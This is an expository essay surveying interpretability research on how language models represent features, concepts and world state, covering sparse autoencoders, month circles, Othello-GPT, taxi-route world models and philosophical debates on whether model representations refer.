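A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as being in French. Researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning that adding a particular vector to the model's internal activity makes the model treat the text as having more of that property.

The design of the output layer favours this arrangement. Call the final activity h. The model has a fixed vector u for each token, and the token's score is u·h. Converting scores to probabilities makes the odds between two tokens a and b satisfy

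ln [p(a) / p(b)] = (u_a − u_b)·h

If French text should multiply the odds of "chat" over "cat" by 100, then (u_chat − u_cat)·h has to rise by ln 100, or about 4.6. Adding one fixed vector to h can do this for this and many other word pairs at once, regardless of what else h represents. As in word2vec, multiplying odds corresponds to adding vectors.

Earlier layers feed into attention and units that also start by taking weighted sums, so directions are convenient there too. But attention and these units can then process their input in more complicated ways, and features don't all have to be single directions. For example, the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found for numbers spans several directions.

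### More features than dimensions

A space with 1,000 dimensions can have only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model probably needs far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit in more features by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, which causes some interference between the features.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic showed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, it kept all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so reading one feature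 also picks up about 0.31 (cos 72°) of its neighbour. The network can remove small errors like this with a threshold, and larger ones occur only when several features are active together. Spaces with thousands of dimensions have room for far more directions with much less overlap.

Superposition would explain why single units in language models often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating the features again. It is a second network that researchers train on a model's recorded activity, and it rebuilds each activity vector h from a long list of candidate directions d:

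h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, and each f is the strength of one feature, which is zero or positive. Training lowers the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, so that only a few features are active at a time.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features. One feature activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. The feature therefore affects what the model writes, at least at strengths far outside the normal range.

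The method has serious weaknesses. The reconstructions in that study accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activity, so they may have missed up to 35 per cent. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a large sample of text. The results also depend on the random starting weights. In *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders on Llama 3 8B in the same way except for those weights, and found that only about 30 per cent of the features matched.

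Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) described a further problem in *A is for Absorption*. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may fail to activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already includes that information. The penalty encourages this because it is smaller for one active feature than for two. Google DeepMind researchers reported in 2025 that simple probes on the raw activity detected harmful requests better than probes on autoencoder features, especially for unfamiliar kinds of request. A sparse autoencoder is therefore one useful way to divide up a model's activity, but its divisions may not match the ones the model uses.

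### A circle of months

Theory can now predict the shape of some representations without examining the model. In several language models, the representations of months lie roughly on a circle and those of years along a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives both shapes from how often pairs of words appear together.

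They began by noting that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are. April goes with May about as often as September goes with October. If this holds exactly, the table of co-occurrences for the months has the same row twelve times, shifted by one place each time. The main patterns in any such table are waves, so each month's vector consists of cosines and sines of its position in the year:

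a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …

where θ is 30 degrees for January, 60 for February and so on. The sizes a₁, a₂ and so on shrink as the waves get faster. For one plausible rate at which co-occurrence falls off with distance, a₂ is about half of a₁. The first two coordinates dominate, and on their own they trace out a circle. Years don't wrap round, so their waves give an open curve instead.

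These are the same kinds of coordinates that Nanda and colleagues found in the modular addition network, where they were necessary for computing sums correctly. Here, they follow from the statistics of the text, whether or not the model uses them.

The predictions closely matched vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal activity of larger language models. The same reasoning applies to places. When nearby American states appear together in text more often than distant ones, the main patterns in their vectors vary slowly across the map. A linear probe can combine a few of these patterns to recover a state's position, and years can be recovered in a similar way. A successful probe for latitude is therefore less surprising than it first appears. Whether models represent the world behind their text more fully than this is a separate question.

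To test whether the circle depended on months occurring together, Karkada and colleagues deleted the counts of how often each month occurred with another. The months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which is also a verb.) Words such as "ski" and "beach" occur more with some months than others, so their counts together still provide information about the time of year. Adding a few strongly seasonal words to the months was enough to recover the order, while adding number words such as "one" and "two" was not. A model can learn how two words relate from their links to other words, even if it never sees them together.

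The proofs cover only word vectors like word2vec's, and the evidence that the theory extends to language models comes from measurements. The theory also leaves out the effect of context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months form a more circular arrangement from layer to layer, and Karkada and colleagues don't explain why. They also don't explain how models represent hierarchies, such as dogs being a kind of animal.

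### Concepts the model can put into words

A geometric pattern in a model's internal activity might not affect what the model does. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for representations in Anthropic's Claude models that affect a wide range of outputs.

For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activity at one position would affect the final activity at that position and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Combining this with the output layer gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to write "spider", now or later, in many kinds of context. These directions are connected to words by construction, but it was an open question whether the model also uses them when it doesn't write the word.

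One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but activity in the model's middle layers was strong along the direction for "spider". When the researchers swapped this direction for the "ant" direction, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, the swap produced the answer that matched the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the directions for the answers themselves took effect only at later layers, so the model apparently uses the animal before it has worked out the number. This is evidence against the possibility that the first swap worked only because the "spider" direction already contains some of the answer 8.

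In another experiment, the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way whether the prompt asked for the capital, the language or the continent, and all three answers changed to fit China. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked most often for countries and least often for numbers. A single representation can therefore feed several different computations, although the many failed trials remain unexplained.

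These directions account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity. The researchers used prompts that asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. They split the model's representation of each item into the part along the word directions and the rest. Swapping the first part for another item's put that item among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the rest, which made up over 90 per cent of the representation, did so in only 5 per cent.

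The remaining activity still matters for ordinary text. After a Spanish passage, replacing the "Spanish" direction with "French" changed the famous author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest word directions at each position badly damaged answers that needed an unstated step but left most next-token predictions unchanged. So next-word prediction has produced representations that the model can use for many purposes, but also a great deal of processing that doesn't depend on them.

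Gurnee and colleagues compare the findings to a theory of conscious access in people but take no position on whether the models experience anything. They studied their own company's models, and they note that their method covers only concepts that a single token can name.

### Do different models converge?

If the structure of text shapes these representations, models trained separately by different people should end up with similar ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that they do, and that the representations become more similar as models improve.

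Activity vectors from two models can't be compared directly, because the models number their dimensions differently. Huh and colleagues instead gave both models the same inputs, found each input's nearest neighbours in each model, and measured how many neighbours the two lists shared. Among 78 image models, those that performed well on a range of tasks agreed with one another more than weak ones did. They also compared image models with language models, using pictures and their captions from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely each caption's nearest neighbours matched the nearest neighbours of its picture in the image models.

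The highest score between images and text was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. With lists of ten neighbours, that means an average of between one and two shared neighbours, compared with about 0.1 expected by chance in a set of a thousand items. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap between the score and 1 is mostly noise or a real difference.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a translator between models that each turn a passage of text into a single vector. They never gave the translator both models' vectors for the same passage. Instead, they trained it to produce vectors that a second network couldn't distinguish from the target model's real ones, and to recover the original vector when translating back. For the best pairs of models, it matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors to their counterparts without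 a mistake. This would be impossible if the two models arranged their passages in unrelated ways.

Huh and colleagues propose that models' representations converge because their data come from the same world. A photograph and a sentence can record the same event. If a model's vector products approximate PMI, and events that occur together leave the same pattern of co-occurrence in pictures as in text, then image and language models should approach the same arrangement of vectors. They found some support for this in colours. An arrangement based on co-occurring pixels in photographs and one based on colour words in language models were both close to how people perceive colours. But they acknowledge that pictures and text often carry different information, since a photograph can't fully convey something like a belief in free speech.

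The models may instead agree because they share training data. Most language models are trained on much the same web pages, as are many of the models that Jha and colleagues translated between, so their result fits either explanation. Shared documents explain less well why image and language models agree, especially when the image models were trained without captions. But people choose what to photograph and what to write about, so both kinds of data may reflect human interests as well as the structure of the world.

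The circle of months suggests that the explanations partly overlap. Two models trained on entirely different documents would probably both learn it, because "ski" often appears with "December" in almost any large collection of English text. The words appear together because much of that text comes from places where December is cold. A collection written mainly in Australia would link "beach" with "December" instead.

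## Do models trained only on sequences represent the world behind them?

Counts of which words occur together are enough to produce the circle of months and a rough map of the American states. A record of a board game is a harder case because it lists the moves but not the positions of the pieces, which determine which moves are legal. A model that predicts the moves well might represent the position, or it might rely on shortcuts that usually give a legal move.

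### What counts as a world model

A world model, in this sense, consists of internal states that track the hidden state of whatever produced the data. The hidden state might be the position on the board in a game, or a taxi's location and destination on a route. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a function φ to map each sequence x to the state φ(x) it leads to. Different sequences can lead to the same state. If a clock starts at 12, the instructions "forward 5, forward 9" and "forward 2" both leave it at 2, so a model that tracks the clock should make the same predictions after either.

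Several kinds of evidence would support the claim that a model represents the world behind its sequences. A probe may recover the world's state from the model's activity, and changing the represented state may change the predictions to fit the altered world. The model should also treat two sequences alike if they end in the same state and differently if they don't, and it should need few examples to learn a new task that depends on the state. Failing these tests is evidence against a world model, even if nearly every next-token prediction is valid.

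Some engineers build world models deliberately, by training a network to predict an environment's next state from its current one. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) contrasts these with implicit world models, in which regularities of the world shape a network's representations because those regularities help it make predictions. If a language model has a world model, it is the implicit kind, so researchers have to look for it by experiment.

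### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and nothing in the data indicated that the squares form a grid or that discs have colours.

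The researchers trained one version of the model on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Another version, trained on about 112,000 championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17 per cent of the time. To rule out memorisation as the explanation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a model without any games that began with it. That model still made illegal predictions only 0.02 per cent of the time, although the missing games make up a quarter of the game tree.

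A two-layer probe classified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent for the model trained on random games, compared with about 25 per cent for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then adjusted the model's activity until the probe's output changed for one square, and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors (illegal moves included or legal moves left out), against 2.68 without the adjustment. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The model can't have memorised moves for those boards, so this is strong evidence that it uses a representation of the board to find legal moves.

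In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model represents whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, not whether it is black or white. This explains why earlier linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent, which had suggested that the model represented the board in a complicated form. Suppose a direction in the activity has the value +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so no fixed weighted sum of that value and the turn can recover its colour. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was 99.6 per cent accurate, compared with 75 per cent for one trained on colours. Adding the probe's directions to the activity also changed which moves the model predicted as legal, with an average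 of 0.10 errors after changing a disc's owner and 0.02 after erasing a disc.

The board representation doesn't account for everything the model does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a simpler calculation may be enough late in the game, when most of the few empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation still changed the model's predictions in late positions, so it apparently uses both methods.

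### Places, dates and programs

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked in Meta's Llama 2 models for a representation of a much larger world than Othello-GPT's. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activity at the end of each name. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the probe accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in the positions of places it had not been trained on. For locations within New York City, the figure was only 36 per cent. Other probes predicted when historical figures died (84 per cent of the variation) and when songs, films and books came out (89 per cent).

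A probe like this could learn the map from its own training data instead of reading it from the model. For example, if the model represented only which country each place is in, the probe could learn to output the latitude of central France for every French place. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore retrained the probe with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was. The average was 7 per cent with the country included and 16 per cent without it, while guessing would give 50 per cent. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from the others, but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, because groupings other than countries could still explain the result.

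In the smallest Llama 2 model, they also found a unit that tracked release dates. Changing its activity changed the decade the model gave for well-known works. They don't claim to have found a complete world model, because a map and a timeline don't show how one event leads to another. Word statistics could supply much of this information, as with the map of the American states.

A running program has a hidden state that changes at every step. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), Jin and Rinard trained a model on 500,000 programs for a robot on an 8 × 8 grid. The robot could move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Each training text contained a program and five pairs of grids from before and after it ran, but none of the grids in between. Given new pairs of grids, the model wrote a correct program 92.4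 per cent of the time. As it wrote, a two-layer probe could read the robot's direction, its position and whether it faced an obstacle, with an average accuracy of 82.3 per cent.

Jin and Rinard tested whether the activity contained only a list of the commands so far, leaving the probe to work out where the robot would be. They gave the commands new meanings, so that "turn right" meant "move", for example, and trained new probes on the same activity to report where the robot would be under those meanings. If the activity were just a list of commands, the new meanings should have been as easy to learn as the old ones. Instead, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 76.1 per cent with the two-layer probe, and from 63.2 to 53.1 per cent with a linear one. The activity therefore reflects the commands' actual meanings. But the 76.1 per cent suggests that a powerful probe can compute much of the answer itself,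 so the original 82.3 per cent probably overstates what the model represents. Unlike Li and colleagues, who edited the represented board, Jin and Rinard didn't edit the represented robot to see whether the program changed.

### A map from single edges

A model can also learn a large structure when its training data contain only the smallest pieces. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) used a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by edges, with many separate paths of equal length running out from a central node. The models learned the edges one at a time, by predicting a neighbour for a given node. They also trained on some of the paths, where they were given the node at the far end and had to produce the route from the centre. The first step of the route is the hardest because it requires working back along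 the whole path.

If the model stores the edges in a lookup table, its score for a pair of nodes u and v is

Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

where Φ(u) is the vector for u and the matrix W holds the list of edges. The vectors themselves can be arbitrary labels. Finding the first step then takes a chain of lookups. Training gives no credit for a partly correct chain, so the time needed to learn it should grow exponentially with its length. Yet when researchers trained transformers on the edges and on the first steps of 75 per cent of the paths, the models could find the first step of the others. On graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, their accuracy was far above chance and in some cases perfect.

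The models had arranged the node vectors to reflect the graph. Nodes on the same path had similar vectors, so the correct first step was the centre's neighbour whose vector was most similar to the far end's. In the simplest version of this arrangement, the score for two nodes u and v is the dot product of their vectors, Φ(u)·Φ(v). This score resembles word2vec's and can be high even if the two nodes never appeared together. Models trained only on the edges developed a similar arrangement, and after fine-tuning on the first steps of some paths, they also did well on unseen paths.

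Noroozizadeh and colleagues found this hard to explain because their models had room for a lookup table, and on small graphs gradient descent found one in two steps but took about 100 to find the geometry. In a simpler network, they traced the geometry to a tendency to favour the strongest patterns in the data, but they don't explain why it appears in transformers. The evidence comes from artificial graphs, and results on similar problems in ordinary language have been mixed. The geometry is also only approximate, so a model that relies on it may produce connections that don't exist.

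### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could learn the graph of Manhattan's streets from taxi directions. The graph had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "north" or "east". Some models were trained on shortest routes, some on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some on random routes.

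The models did very well on the usual measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was possible, and 97 per cent of the routes from the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest available. But valid predictions can be weak evidence that a model represents the world behind the sequences. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A column remains a legal move until it is full, so a model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven will suggest a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions, although it represents nothing about the board.

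They designed two tests that look further ahead. In both, the model accepts a sequence of turns if it gives every turn a probability above 1 per cent. The compression test compares two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The same sequences of turns are possible from there, so the model fails if it accepts a sequence after one route but not the other. The distinction test compares routes that lead to different situations. It finds the shortest sequences that are possible in one situation but not the other, and measures how many of them the model accepts only where they are possible.

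| Training routes | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 6% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 92% | 5% | 24% | 4% |
| Random | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

For the detours in the table, Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of the model's turns with the possible turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. A valid route to the destination always remained. For the model trained on shortest routes, replacing 1 per cent of turns cut the share of its routes that were valid from 99 to 66 per cent.

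They also used the models' routes to reconstruct a street map. Even the map from the model trained on random routes contained impossible streets, such as one labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one.

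The compression test is strict because a single disagreement about what is possible counts as a failure for that pair of routes. The model trained on random routes failed it half the time but still handled detours well, so a low compression score doesn't always mean a model will be unreliable. The other two models did badly on both new tests and on detours, although the earlier measures had shown little sign of a problem.

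Vafa and colleagues then applied their tests to the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well and kept making legal moves when the researchers replaced its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on championship games failed to recognize that two openings led to the same board for most of the pairs tested, and it made illegal moves as soon as the researchers began replacing its moves.

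### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, but Isaac Newton explained those orbits with a law of gravitation that also applied to other problems. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues tested in their 2025 study whether a model trained to predict orbits would move from Kepler's kind of knowledge to Newton's. They simulated planets moving round a sun and trained a transformer on their coordinates at regular intervals. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

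They then fine-tuned the model on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet. Its predictions were poor, although a few examples should have been enough for a model that already represented orbits in Newton's terms. When the researchers searched for a formula that matched the predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravitation, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

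This was one case of a more general test, which the researchers call an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, which looks for information in a model's activity, it examines what the model learns from new data. With Othello, for example, the researchers randomly label each arrangement of the board 0 or 1. They fine-tune a copy of the model on a few labelled lists of moves and see how it labels other lists, then repeat this with many different labellings. If the model relies on the board, two lists that lead to the same board should get the same label every time, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different labels. The models they tested tended to treat different boards alike when the same next moves were legal.

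A model could score low on this test and still represent the board in its activations. Fine-tuning on a few examples may pick up whichever features are easiest to use, such as the set of legal moves, which the output layer uses to predict the next move.

The force test also depends on the planet's own mass, which a model barely needs to predict the planet's path around a much heavier sun. This might explain errors in the size of the forces, but it less easily explains why the law changes from sample to sample. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted with as many as 20 billion tokens of training data. It calls the cause unclear and examines how a transformer's inductive biases affect the world model it learns.

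### Larger models and partial models

Most of these networks were trained on a single kind of sequence, so they may be a poor guide to large language models. Size alone doesn't seem to prevent a model from learning the Othello board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello games and report that all of them recovered the board's layout. But those models were also trained on Othello games, so the result is little evidence of what a model learns from ordinary text.

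Vafa and colleagues ran their 2024 tests on general language models too, using puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it judged the same further clues to be allowed in only 21 per cent of cases. A general model can therefore also solve problems without consistently tracking the possibilities, though much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4.

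Large language models have far more varied training data. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that predicting tokens in sufficiently diverse data may produce a mixture of predictive models, covering actions, their effects and interactions. The taxi results give some support to the idea that variety matters, since training on random routes produced a much better map than training on shortest routes. The random set was also about 30 times as large, and the model trained on it had more parameters. But the model trained on altered street lengths had as many parameters as the random-route model and over ten times as many routes as the shortest-route model, yet it did no better than the shortest-route model on the compression test. This makes it less likely that size alone explains the better map.

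A mixture of partial models would also explain why the positive and negative results can both be right. In the taxi model trained on shortest routes, a probe could identify the current intersection 91 per cent of the time, yet the model usually failed to treat two routes to the same intersection alike. It evidently represented the location, but its predictions also depended on how the taxi had got there. This shortcut is adequate for shortest routes, which rarely reach a place from an odd direction, but the model failed on detours, which do. Othello-GPT likewise seems to combine a representation of the board with a simpler method for positions late in the game.

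Calling a world model partial explains little unless we can also say where the model will fail. We can for the taxi model, which failed where routes departed from those in training. The orbit model is harder to explain this way, because its force laws changed even between samples of the kind of orbit it predicted well. It may track positions and speeds accurately enough to extend an orbit without representing anything that corresponds to force.

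## Do learned representations mean anything?

One of the taxi models contains a state that tracks the taxi's location, and swapping one direction in Claude's activity can change its answer from Paris to Beijing. Researchers say that the state represents an intersection and that the direction represents a country. Philosophers ask what would make such claims true. The state and the direction might only correlate with intersections and countries, in which case any meaning comes from the people who study the models.

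### Three kinds of meaning

"Meaning" can be a word's relations to other words. "Bear" goes with "fur" and "cave", and anyone who accepts that something is a bear should accept that it is an animal. Meaning can also be reference, the connection between the word and actual bears, or it can be what a speaker intends. A hiker who shouts "Bear!" intends to warn companions of danger.

Two phrases can refer to the same thing but relate differently to other words, as "the capital of France" and "the host of the 2024 Summer Olympics" do. A speaker can also intend something the words don't refer to. For example, someone who says "it's cold in here" may be asking for the window to be closed.

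Language models learn a lot about the relations between words, because those relations affect which words appear together. The dispute is mainly about reference and intention.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language from nothing but a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Every definition consists of more unknown words. His argument runs roughly as follows:

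1. A computer program handles symbols by their shapes, using rules about which shapes go with which.
2. All it can find out about one symbol is how that symbol relates to others.
3. Relations among symbols don't determine what any of them refers to.
4. Any meaning the symbols have therefore comes from the people who interpret them.

Harnad was criticising programs with explicit symbols and rules, and he thought neural networks could help. They could learn to recognise horses and stripes from sensory input, and a system with symbols for both could then learn "zebra" from a description. A model trained only on text has no sensory input. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Harnad's worry applies to such a model too, with vectors in place of symbols.

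Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers one islander in place of the other. Small talk goes well. Then the islander writes that a bear is chasing her, that she has only some sticks, and that she needs to know what to do. The octopus has never encountered bears or sticks and can't help. Bender and Koller's reasoning is:

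1. Meaning is the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.
2. Training text contains only the expressions.
3. Nobody can work out the relation from the expressions alone.
4. A system that learns only from text therefore can't learn meaning.

The story makes a prediction about behaviour and a claim about meaning. The prediction, that such a system will reveal its lack of understanding, has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often give plausible answers to questions of this kind. One reason is that models train on far more text than two islanders could exchange, including many texts about bears. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore changed the story so that the islanders might never notice the switch. The claim about meaning still applies, because the system's advice could be useful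 even if only the islander understood it.

They also dispute how sharply Bender and Koller separate expressions from the world. People tend to narrate events in the order they happened, as in "I came, I saw, I conquered", and to put words for related things close together. Patterns in text therefore carry information about the world, but this doesn't show that a model's states refer to anything in it.

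### Meaning as conceptual role

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its role among other concepts, and that meaning doesn't depend on reference. People know what "unicorn" means, although there are no unicorns, because they know how unicorns would relate to horses, horns and legends. On this account, to tell whether a model has meanings, we have to examine how its internal states relate to one another, because knowing that it trained on text isn't enough.

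This works best for words such as "and", "or" and "therefore". Someone who knows which inferences "and" allows knows its full meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model could learn such words fully from text.

It works less well for words that refer to particular things. Suppose the months form a perfectly regular circle in a model's activity. If we move every label one place round, so that the point for January now stands for February, all the distances stay the same. The circle alone therefore can't determine which point is January. Links to "ski" and "beach" would identify it, but only if something determines what those words refer to. The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general version of this problem in 1928. We can pair any twelve objects, such as coins in a pocket, with the months and define a relation among them that matches the order of the year. Since a matching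 structure is so easy to find, it can't explain reference on its own.

Conceptual role also doesn't explain what makes a statement true. "Paris is north of Madrid" is true because of where the two cities are, and a network of concepts could be coherent and still represent Paris as south of Madrid.

### Reference through other people's words

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, draws on a tradition in philosophy that explains reference by a word's history instead of what the speaker knows. Hilary Putnam, who couldn't tell an elm from a beech, argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community that used it for them. A name can likewise pass from speaker to speaker for centuries and still refer to the person who first bore it.

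If ants happened to trace "Paris" in the sand, the marks would not refer to the city, because nothing connects them to it. A model's word "Paris", however, comes from millions of uses by people who were talking about the city. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the model's words to refer, so we can't conclude that they don't refer just because the model was trained only on text.

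How a speaker joins the chain is less clear. Saul Kripke, who developed the idea for names, required each new speaker to intend to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If that is necessary, we again have to ask whether a model has intentions. If it isn't, we need some other reason why a model refers and a photocopier doesn't. The account also covers only the words a model produces, not whether any state inside the model is about Paris. And a model could refer to elms while getting everything about them wrong.

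### Functions acquired in training

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply to language models a theory that philosophers developed mostly for brains. Edges cause some neurons in the visual cortex to fire, so those neurons carry information about edges. Smoke also carries information about fire, but we don't call smoke mistaken when there is no fire. The neurons are different because evolution selected them for detecting edges. That is their function, so firing when there is no edge is an error. On this theory, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has a history that gave it the function of doing so.

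Most people have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because others have told them about it. A language model also gets its information through people, and Coelho Mollo and Millière regard it as another link in the chain that passes information along.

They point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of fine-tuning, as the relevant history. People rank several answers to the same prompt by standards such as truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and further training moves the chatbot towards answers that would rank highly. Suppose this strengthens an internal state that leads the chatbot to name Canberra as Australia's capital. The state succeeded because Canberra is the capital, and this success gives the state a function that concerns the world. If the state later leads the chatbot to say "Sydney", it has failed at that function.

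On this theory, sensory input is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model trained to predict the next few seconds of recordings of everything that millions of people have seen, heard and done. It would connect "football" with the sight and feel of kicking a ball. But it would still be trained only to predict recordings, and linking one recorded pattern to another doesn't explain how either comes to be about footballs. They make the same objection to Harnad's remedy.

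In their summary of the 2026 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough without fine-tuning. Their best case is a board-game model, such as Othello-GPT, in which tracking the board improves the predictions.

Human feedback is a weaker link to the world than it first appears, because raters reward what they believe. If they all thought Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would reinforce the answer "Sydney". The state's function might be to name the capital or to match the raters' beliefs, and where the raters are right, training can't distinguish the two. A commenter on the 2026 summary raised another difficulty, which is that engineers also tune simple industrial controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour, so the theory may imply that those states refer too. That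 is awkward only if reference is supposed to be impressive, and Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that states can have content in a system that understands nothing.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts much of the framework and agrees that connecting representations to the world is the relevant problem, but holds that it remains unsolved for language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves ask whether a theory built for animals is the right one for networks. They add that a model's states might track features of the world that match no human concept.

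### When is an internal state a representation?

Researchers who study networks need a standard they can apply without first settling these disputes. In *Operationalizing representation in natural language processing* (2023), Jacqueline Harding proposed that a pattern of activity represents a property, such as which country a text is about, if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

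A state inside a model carries information about France if its activity changes the probability that a passage is about France. Suppose researchers run the model on 100 passages about France and 100 about other countries, and the state is active for 90 of the first group and five of the second. A passage that activates it is about 95 per cent likely to be about France, up from 50 per cent. The researchers would include passages that mention the Loire and the Élysée Palace but never name the country, to check that the state doesn't only detect the word "France". Even a perfect correlation would not show that the state means France. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that such information is everywhere in nature and requires no cognitive system.

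An intervention can test whether the model uses this information. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "France" for "China" in Claude's activity, Claude's answers about the country changed to match. *Use and usability* (2026) applies a similar criterion to brains, where information in one area may not count as a representation if no other part of the system receives it.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes Harding's condition that the system must use the information "to perform task D". Under this condition, a state could represent a country when the model names its capital but not when the model continues a passage. The paper objects that tying representation to single tasks makes the concept less useful for explaining behaviour in general.

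**Misrepresentation.** If the model is given a passage about Paris, Texas, the state for France might become active, and the model might write that the locals speak French. It is natural to say that the state misrepresented the country and that this explains the mistake. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a network judges whether two faces show the same expression. When an internal state wrongly marks them as the same, this helps explain why the final answer is wrong. According to *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), a representation can be false, but information is always true.

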